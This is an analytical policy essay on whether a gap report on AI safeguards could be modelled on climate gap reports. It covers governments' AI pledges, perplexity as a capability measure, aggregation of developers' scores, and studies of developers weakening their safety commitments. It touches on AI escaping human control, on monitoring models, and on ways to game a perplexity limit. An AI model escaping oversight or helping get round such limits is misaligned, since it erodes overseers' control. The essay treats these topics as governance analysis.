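The tracker also combines its national estimates into a projection of global warming, which does not require it to decide what each country owes. For countries it does not analyse, it uses another tool's estimates of their pledges or assumes business as usual. It then extends emissions to 2100 and runs a climate model many times to get a median, as Climate Action Tracker's *Global emissions and temperature* explains. In November 2026, Climate Action Tracker projected:

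| Scenario | Median warming by 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.7°C | 2.2–3.4°C |
| 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.1–3.2°C |
| The same plus submitted and binding long-term targets | 2.1°C | 1.7–2.6°C |
| Optimistic: all announced targets, including net zero | 1.9°C | 1.5–2.4°C |

Near-term targets lower the projection by only 0.1°C, and most of the improvement in the table depends on long-term promises. Some countries have set targets so weak that their current policies will already keep emissions lower. India's unconditional target for 2035 would allow 6.3 GtCO2e, more than the tracker expects India to emit under current policies. In such cases, the tracker uses the policy projection in its targets scenario, so a weak target can't raise projected warming.

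The tracker's figures sometimes differ from UNEP's. In November 2025, UNEP projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries kept their pledges, while Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* gave 2.6°C for largely the same pledges.

The tracker reports a median, while UNEP's headline figure uses a 66% chance. Converting UNEP's figure to a median would lower it and increase the difference between the two estimates.

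Part of the difference is due to the United States. UNEP's range still included the American pledges, whereas the tracker's researchers say they had already accounted for the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. They put the effect of removing the American targets at 0.06–0.07°C.

The rest probably comes from how each body projects emissions from 2035, the target year of the last pledges, to 2100. The tracker finds where each region's emissions rank among the IPCC's scenarios and holds that rank constant until 2100. UNEP also assumes that countries keep up their level of effort, but there is more than one way to model this, and the effect of a small difference in method can grow over six decades.

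A year later, both bodies projected 2.6°C under the pledges. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because UNEP's 2026 report used the tracker's 2025 data, according to the tracker, and NewClimate Institute staff help write UNEP's report. The two figures also still refer to different probabilities, so UNEP's median would be somewhat below 2.6°C.

### The dispute over fair shares

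The national ratings are more controversial than the global projections, and a change of method in 2021 shows why. Until then, the tracker rated only countries' targets, and compared them only with each country's fair share. It rated India's target "2°C compatible", meaning it was within the range of what could be fair but not strict enough for the Paris Agreement. Indian officials often cited this rating when other countries questioned them, according to Down To Earth's *India's climate action highly insufficient*. Under the new method, India's rating fell to "Highly insufficient", although India did not update its pledge until 2022.

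Climate Action Tracker's *Redefining climate action* gives two reasons for the change. Policies matter as well as targets, and so little of the world's carbon budget was left that every country now had to move towards net zero. Many fair-share studies still allowed some countries to keep emitting at high levels. Ethiopia, for instance, faced no limit on its emissions under a fair-share approach because it had contributed so little to climate change.

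The physical argument for the change is sound, but the new method can lower a country's rating because it hasn't planned cuts that, by the tracker's own reasoning, other countries should help pay for. Climate Action Tracker's *India* still rates India "Highly insufficient" overall. India's policies and unconditional target are rated "Insufficient" on fair share, while its conditional target is rated "Highly insufficient" on the domestic pathway. The conditional target's rating and the rule of rounding down together determine the overall rating. On fair share alone, India would have been rated one category higher, which is still far from compatible with 1.5°C.

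Mongabay India's commentary *Rethinking India's climate plan through equity, delivery and intent* (2026) objects to measuring every country against a common temperature goal, because this overlooks development needs, scarce finance and historical responsibility. The criticism applies to domestic pathways, which leave out these factors by design, but less to the fair-share ratings, which include responsibility and capability.

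Other researchers think that fair-share studies are often too generous to large emitters. In *Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity*, Robiou du Pont (2023) points out that most of these studies start from each country's current emissions and move gradually towards a fair allocation. A country that emits a lot today therefore keeps a large allowance in the early years, whatever fairness principle the study adopts. If the study applied its principle immediately, that country would have to do much more, by cutting emissions at home or paying for cuts elsewhere.

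The choice of framework can also affect how many countries seem to be falling short. The Climate Vulnerable Forum and V20, a group of countries especially exposed to climate change, use a single equity framework in *Fair Share Pathways to Combat Global Climate Breakdown*. They find that most parties to the Paris Agreement are already doing their fair share to limit warming to 1.5°C. This is partly compatible with the tracker's seemingly opposite results, because most countries emit little, so a majority can be doing enough while a minority of large emitters leaves a wide gap.

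The tracker's defence is that it shows the range of what counts as fair in published studies instead of choosing one principle, so a target too weak for the whole range would fail on almost any principle. Ganti, Geiges and colleagues, who include researchers from both of the tracker's parent organisations, developed this approach in *Fair National Greenhouse Gas Reduction Targets Under Multiple Equity Perspectives*. The defence works well for the range but less well for a rating, because the tracker has to reduce the range to a single threshold and the studies do not determine how.

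Ritz showed how much the threshold can depend on which outliers are removed. Under the formula used before the 2021 change, only the highest and lowest estimates affected the threshold, regardless of how many lay between them. For 2020, one estimate put the EU's allowed emissions at 6,141 MtCO2e, although the median in its category was 3,779. The tracker removed this and two other outliers and got a 2°C threshold of 3,425 MtCO2e. Keeping all the estimates would have given 4,254. Removing only the highest would have given 3,051, and removing only the lowest 4,672.

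These differences could change a rating. If the EU had cut its emissions by 25% from 1990, it would have emitted 4,245 MtCO2e, which is far above the threshold the tracker used but just within the one it would have got by keeping every estimate.

Ritz notes that claimants cited the tracker in cases before the European Court of Human Rights and Germany's Constitutional Court. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The 25% figure came from a 2007 IPCC table summarising 16 equity studies. Niklas Höhne, one of the table's two authors, later founded the tracker. According to the tracker's 2019 data, the same cut across the EU was closer to a 3°C pathway than to a 2°C one.

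The current method weights the seven categories equally, then handles outliers by a fixed rule, trimming 5% from each end of the range. This reduces the influence of a single extreme study, but the threshold still depends on the two ends of the range. The principles are also not weighted equally, because some categories overlap. Historical responsibility, for example, has its own category and also appears in one that combines it with capability and need.

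Ritz preferred the PRIMAP Equity tool, which also contributes to the tracker's calculations and which Climate Analytics developed with the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. It uses three criteria: historical responsibility, capacity to cut emissions and potential to cut them. The tool assigns random weights to the criteria, calculates each country's allowance, and repeats the process many times. Every run uses the same emissions data, which the researchers can update, whereas the published studies rely on different and often old data. Because the criteria do not overlap in an uncontrolled way, the median of all the runs is a meaningful summary.

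Ritz concluded that this was the best available way to divide a global carbon budget among countries. However, the tool was not public, so the assessment relied on a description from 2017. Random weights avoid favouring one criterion over another, but only among the criteria that the designers included. The tool also cannot divide a global budget until someone has set its size by choosing a temperature limit and the probability of staying within it. Ritz regarded that choice as the main problem still to solve.

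## The case that AI has no measurable gap without an agreed goal

Climate analysts agree that they are dividing a carbon budget, even though they disagree about how to divide it. A sceptic can argue that an AI gap report would have nothing comparable to measure. Governments want different things from AI, their promises rarely contain a number, and nobody has a unit for AI risk. Even if each developer's safeguards had a score, adding the scores together might make no sense.

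### Governments disagree about the aim

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In September the two co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence", which also appear in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

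- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
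- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A government could accept all four without committing to any outcome by any date. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

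*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the statements that governments made in Geneva. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". Japan also left out human rights, so the division is not simply between rich and poor countries. A government that omits a subject from a short statement does not necessarily oppose it, so the statements are better evidence of different priorities than of open conflict.

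Different priorities are still a problem for a gap report, and a more basic one than a missing number. Governments negotiating the temperature limits disagreed about how much warming to accept, but they were all trying to limit the same thing. With AI, some governments care most about access, others about rights and others about preventing catastrophes. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another, and an institute can't work out from analysis which one it should measure.

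The founding documents of AI governance show a similar pattern. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 documents from bodies including the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and the UN. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand and found 75 distinct concepts, of which 18 appeared in all six. The team also ran a topic model, which groups sentences by subject, on all 13. They identified 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others. Only 26 of the 132 different topics, about a fifth, appeared in both groups.

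The researchers concluded that the criteria for success are "not universal". They also found that institutions use words such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" to express different values, so an analyst who counted shared vocabulary would overestimate how much the institutions agree.

The low overlap partly reflects which documents the team chose. Eight of the 13 came from EU bodies, and several of those were guidance on a single law, which covers subjects that a declaration of principles does not. The team also found that all the institutions expected trustworthy AI to be achievable and wanted many kinds of organisation to take part in governing it.

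A supporter of a gap report can reply that the report needs only one aim that enough governments share. The scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! thought that universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. An aim without a number can be enough to start with, as UNEP's Adaptation Gap Report shows. However, this reply is stronger for a capacity gap than for a safeguards gap, because the same scholars found very little in the statements about where governments would work together to stop AI from threatening peace or security.

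Governments may soon agree on more. The Dialogue's co-chairs must hold consultations on "common understandings on priority areas" before its second meeting, in New York in May 2027. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. A list of priority areas would help a publisher decide what to measure, but it would not define how much is enough.

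### Few government pledges can be counted

A publisher could try to avoid the dispute over aims by holding governments to their own promises. The table lists what they promised in their declarations at the four main AI summits and in the US–China talks of 2026.

| Meeting | Governments | Main promises | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Identify shared risks, study them together and develop policies based on risk | Whether the joint scientific work took place |
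| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU in the leaders' declaration, 27 and the EU in the ministers' statement | Link up national AI safety institutes; develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | Whether the institutes cooperate, and whether proposals appeared in time |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, without the US and the UK | Widen access; make AI open, transparent, safe and sustainable; study its effects on energy and jobs | Whether the promised studies exist |
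| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the US and China | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills, trustworthy AI and energy efficiency | Whether the promised shared platforms exist |
| US–China talks, September and November 2026 | The US and China | Hold a regular dialogue, open a channel for AI incidents and keep AI under human control | Whether the channel exists and officials use it |

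The US–China promises are the hardest to define precisely. Axios reported the dialogue and the incident channel in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the November talks in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026), so there is no text to check their actions against.

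Smaller groups of governments have made similar promises. In the summer of 2026, for example, advanced economies committed to child-safety measures such as age-appropriate AI systems, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

None of the promises in the table specifies an amount of safety. The numbers from the summits were mostly sums of money, such as the roughly $400 million with which France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, in Paris. Analysts can't convert a promise to make AI trustworthy into an amount of safety the way they can convert a promise of new solar power into an estimate of emissions avoided.

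The best reply is that a promise can be checked even if it contains no quantity. For example, we can check whether a government opened an incident channel. If it made ten such promises and kept eight, its implementation gap is two promises. Companies have made more detailed pledges than governments, and those are easier to check.

The Seoul promise on thresholds shows how far this method can go. The ministers promised that before the Paris summit they would develop proposals on the level of risk that would count as severe. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, but this does not necessarily mean the ministers broke their promise. They had promised only to develop proposals, so a draft circulated among officials might have been enough.

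Counting kept promises also rewards governments for promising little, as with weak climate targets. Even a perfect record would not show that the promises were sufficient. Under the second argument, therefore, an implementation gap in AI can be measured, but an equivalent of the emissions gap cannot, because that requires an independent estimate of need.

### AI risk has no common unit

Such an estimate would need a common unit, but the harms AI could cause have no natural one. AI could make fraud cheaper, discriminate against job applicants, escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon.

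Insurers compare different kinds of risk by multiplying the probability of each loss by its cost. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year if the annual chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000, but only $100 million if it is one in 100,000. Without a record of such catastrophes, analysts could defend either probability, and the gap would depend almost entirely on which one they chose.

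In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a unit for a narrower quantity, the capability of AI models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

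#### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model sees the word "The" and has to predict the rest of the sentence "The ship left the harbour", one word at a time. Before each word appears, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Only the probability it gave to the correct word counts:

| Correct word | Probability the model gave it | Surprise (−ln of the probability) |
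|---|---|---|
| ship | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| left | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| harbour | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average | – | 0.80 |

The average surprise, 0.80, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely words. A better model would give the correct words higher probabilities and get a lower score.

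A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the technical case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argued that most advances in AI come from training models to predict data better, and published OpenAI's own scores. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' summary of the essay, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to going from 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

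#### What perplexity misses

Perplexity is attractive for a gap report because it puts every model on one scale, but it has several problems, some easier to fix than others.

Developers divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. The total surprise in the example is 3.22, which gives a score of 0.80 if spread over four tokens but 0.54 if spread over six, although the model predicted the sentence equally well. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company also tests its models on its own data, so only the shapes of their published curves are comparable. A common test text, scored per character instead of per token, would solve most of these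 problems.

A harder problem is that perplexity leaves out part of the training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever works. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in the company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss does not reflect this second stage and so misses much of what makes models capable. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

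Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. The analysis covered 19 models with publicly downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov compared their perplexity, measured in a way that did not depend on tokens, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Capabilities therefore advanced 52% as fast without any improvement in perplexity (95% confidence interval 35–75%).

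If the same holds for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would slow progress that much, particularly once the cap gave developers a reason to work harder on everything else. Kaplan also worried about incentives, saying that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

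Developers trying to stay within a limit might also be able to game the measure by artificially raising their models' perplexity, a problem that Ivanov mentioned but did not study. Making a model look worse at predicting text takes little effort. If the model in the example had given "harbour" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5, that one word would have raised its log-perplexity from 0.80 to 2.36. In Ivanov's extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

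The most serious difficulty for a gap report is that perplexity is a poor measure of danger. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given quantity of carbon dioxide will cause, but an analyst who knows that a model has reached a score of 0.70 still doesn't know what harm it could do. When OpenAI published its curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

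#### What the proposal would still add

Supporters of the measure don't claim that it is complete. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan, despite his objections, published Anthropic's curve and offered to work on shared measures. Mowshowitz considers perplexity highly useful even though scores are comparable only between models from the same developer. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, called it a natural metric to track and set limits around. Converting methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent is also imperfect, since the result depends on the number of years over which scientists count the warming, but it is based on measured physics, and perplexity has no such basis as a measure of harm.

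Even if developers agreed on a unit, they would still need to agree on a benchmark. If they set the first limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70, for example, a model at 0.76 would be 0.06 away from it, and there would be a gap if someone passed 0.70 without the required safeguards. OpenAI did not propose a number. As Constantin noted, it also did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That criterion may be more useful to a gap report than perplexity, because it ties the capability allowed to the state of the safeguards.

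### Safeguards may not add up

Even if every developer had a fair score for its safeguards, a sceptic could object to combining the scores. One country's extra emissions cuts can make up for another's failure because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. But one developer's excellent security does not protect a model that another developer has left exposed.

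Suppose five developers score 90, 90, 90, 90 and 20 out of 100. Their average is 76, which sounds respectable. Two different improvements would each raise it to 80:

| | Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90, 90, 90, 90, 20 | 76 | 67 | 20 |
| The four strongest improve | 95, 95, 95, 95, 20 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| The weakest improves | 90, 90, 90, 90, 40 | 80 | 77 | 40 |

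These improvements would look equal in a report that published only the average. But if the main danger comes from the weakest developer, the first improvement does almost nothing to reduce it.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined a circular island where each citizen builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the lowest dyke determines how safe everyone is. Some goods depend instead on the best effort. For example, if one developer discovers a safety technique and shares it, the others can use it however little research they do themselves.

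The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the same issue for indices that combine several indicators into one number. Taking an average assumes that a high score on one indicator can compensate for a low score on another. In the handbook's example, a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same average as one with 6, 6, 6 and 6. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, allows less compensation and gives the first country 2.1 and the second 6. The UN Development Programme switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010, partly for this reason.

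Which method is right for AI depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose the five scores are the percentages of attacks that each developer would stop:

- **Attackers choose a developer at random.** They succeed 24% of the time, which is exactly 100 minus the average of 76. The average is the right summary here. It also suits everyday harms such as fraud, where people misuse whichever system they already have, although the analyst should then weight each developer by its number of users.
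- **Attackers know which developer is weakest.** They go there and succeed 80% of the time. The minimum is the right summary, and the other four scores are irrelevant.
- **Attackers try all five, and one success is enough.** If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.9⁴ × 0.2), or 87%. Raising the weakest developer to 90 would lower this only to 41%.

In the last case the minimum is also misleading, because five fairly good defences still leave a large chance that at least one fails. Theft of a dangerous model could work like this, since one stolen copy may be enough to cause harm anywhere.

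The developer with the lowest score is also not always the weakest link. If the developer that scores 20 makes only a simple translation tool, its poor safeguards may not matter much. The lowest score is meaningful only among developers whose systems could cause the harm in question, so the analyst needs to set a capability threshold before comparing scores.

Publishing a minimum can also lead people to do less. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment in which groups of 14 to 16 people chose a level of effort in each of ten rounds. Each person's payment depended on their own effort and on the lowest effort in the group, which the experimenters announced after every round. Everyone would have earned the most if all had chosen the highest level, but most players soon dropped to the lowest, because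 effort above the group's minimum cost them money and gained them nothing. AI developers have other reasons to protect their systems, such as the law and their reputation, so the experiment is only a warning about what could happen.

The reply to the fourth argument is that a gap report does not have to combine its scores. Climate Action Tracker rates governments one by one, and an AI report could list each developer's safeguards separately for each kind of danger. Separate listing is right when the scores concern different dangers, since good protection against theft can't compensate for poor protection against biological misuse. It is also safest when analysts do not know how the harm would come about, because readers can then take the average or the minimum themselves. The publisher would give up a single figure for the whole world, like UNEP's 16 GtCO2e.

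## The case for measuring a gap in AI safeguards

A list of developers' safeguards shows a gap only when compared with a benchmark. Governments have not agreed how much harm from AI they would tolerate, but supporters of measuring a safeguards gap think an intermediate benchmark can be used instead. Fire inspectors, similarly, check whether a building has the exits and fire doors that the code requires, without knowing how many deaths from fire society would accept.

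The method depends on a good benchmark. A building could pass every inspection and still be dangerous if the fire doors required by the building code did little to slow a fire. Outsiders have to be able to check whether developers meet a benchmark for AI safeguards, and meeting it has to make people safer. The main candidates are developers' own promises, outside experts' expectations of them, and the safeguards that their systems' capabilities require.

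### What developers have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems.) Most of the large American developers signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. So did Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. Four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, contains these main promises:

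- Assess the risks of each frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
- Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it.
- Explain how to keep risks below the thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model at all if that proves impossible.
- Publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit of February 2025.

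The promise to publish a framework is the easiest of these to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with a published framework and six signatories without one. Two others are hard to classify, because IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as having broken the promise. Counting IBM and Samsung as having kept it would reduce that number to six.

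Finding out whether a company follows its published framework is much harder. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades the commitments as written may have to do a lot of interpretation. One alternative is to turn each commitment into specific controls, as auditors do in finance. For example, a promise to protect a model from theft could become a rule that a reviewer can check, such as requiring a second person's approval before anyone can copy the model.

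#### The White House commitments

The most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their promises concerns an older set. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple signed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One commitment was to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could use to run it elsewhere. The researchers split this commitment into three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits which staff have access.

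Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%, so the researchers could not confirm almost half of what the companies had promised.

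The scores measure a gap in public evidence, which may be larger or smaller than the gap in conduct. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public proof, even if it had privately kept its promise. This matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit only the lower figure.) Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and several of the signatories don't develop many models of their own.

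Other scores were generous. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Among the eight that made them, the average was 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

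Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the commitments, which were vague and applied equally to companies with very different businesses, and which nobody was responsible for monitoring. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report within, say, six months of making a promise, listing what they did to keep it. Such reports would remove much of the guesswork from measuring an implementation gap.

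#### When developers weaken their promises

The White House scores describe the situation at the end of 2024, and some leading companies have since weakened their safety policies. The clearest case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company introduced in 2023 and other developers then imitated. Anthropic had described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it could not put those measures in place.

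In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also stopped promising to reach, on its own, a level of security that could protect its models from theft by governments, and now only recommends that level for the whole industry.

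A company can close an implementation gap by weakening its promise, without making anyone safer. Suppose one of Anthropic's models had become capable enough to need the stronger security, but the company's security had stayed the same. Anthropic would have fallen short of its promise under the old policy but kept it under the new one.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund defend the change with some reservations. Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They think it is better to admit such limits than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to promise less.

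Even if a developer had good reason to change a promise, the publisher of a gap report would need to prevent the change from shrinking the gap. It could archive every promise and measure developers against both the original and the latest version. The difference between the two results would show how much of any improvement came from rewriting the promise.

An archive would be useful in any case, because some companies have weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Seoul commitments let developers change their approach but require them to explain publicly what they changed and why.

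Some newer promises would be hard to score. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither company specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

### What outside experts expect

A company can't lower a standard that someone else has set. The best-known outside standard is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The institute is a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. It uses 37 indicators in six domains to grade nine companies:

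| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers consider | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders test models before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Results in safety tests and responses to serious incidents | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether measurable thresholds trigger specific responses | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
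| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about how the company wants its models to behave | B+ |

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. They also sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies from A to F, each covering the domains they knew best. The institute provided grading scales but did not fix how much each indicator should count within a domain. It averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score:

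| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The index is easy to turn into a gap report. If the benchmark is an A, worth 4.0 points, Anthropic's gap is 1.34 points and Mistral's is 3.67. Mistral and Z.ai both signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published a safety framework more than a year after the deadline.

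The scores are more informative than the letter grades. A C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B− is worth 2.7, so the institute seems to round down. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic a B− and OpenAI a C+, and xAI would have passed with a D−. The institute does give OpenAI a C+ at one point in its text.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause near dangerous thresholds. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and its leadership can overrule its internal safety advisers. Few companies with a framework had set numerical thresholds. The reviewers' standard was independent of the companies' promises, so weakening a promise could lower a company's grade. The same change would have made an implementation gap look smaller.

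#### Who chooses the standard

An obvious objection is that the institute chose the experts and the indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because the businesses using those models can add their own safety controls. A panel more concerned about concentration of power might have given Mistral a better grade.

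The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of a B and a D. Publishing the spread of grades for each domain, the equivalent of UNEP's ranges, would help even without the reviewers' names.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, made the choice of standard less subjective by adapting 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They then assessed the 12 published frameworks against these criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies could dismiss this as unfair, since a young industry can hardly match practices that others developed over decades.

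So the researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice of any developer on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 20% on two equally important criteria and another scored 30% and 60%, the ceiling would be the average of 80% and 60%, or 70%. The ceiling for the real frameworks was 54%, which put the median company 36 percentage points below what the industry had already committed to somewhere:

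| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

Experts still chose the criteria, but the companies set the standard. A developer can't easily claim that a commitment is impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap is largest in governance, where Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy established practice from other industries.

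However, because the peer ceiling is the highest score any company achieves, the gap can shrink when a leading company gets worse. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive responsible for risk in any detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. The next best companies scored 25%, and the median was zero. If Anthropic abolished the role, the gap would fall from 75 points to 25, even if no other company changed anything. A publisher could prevent this by never lowering the ceiling.

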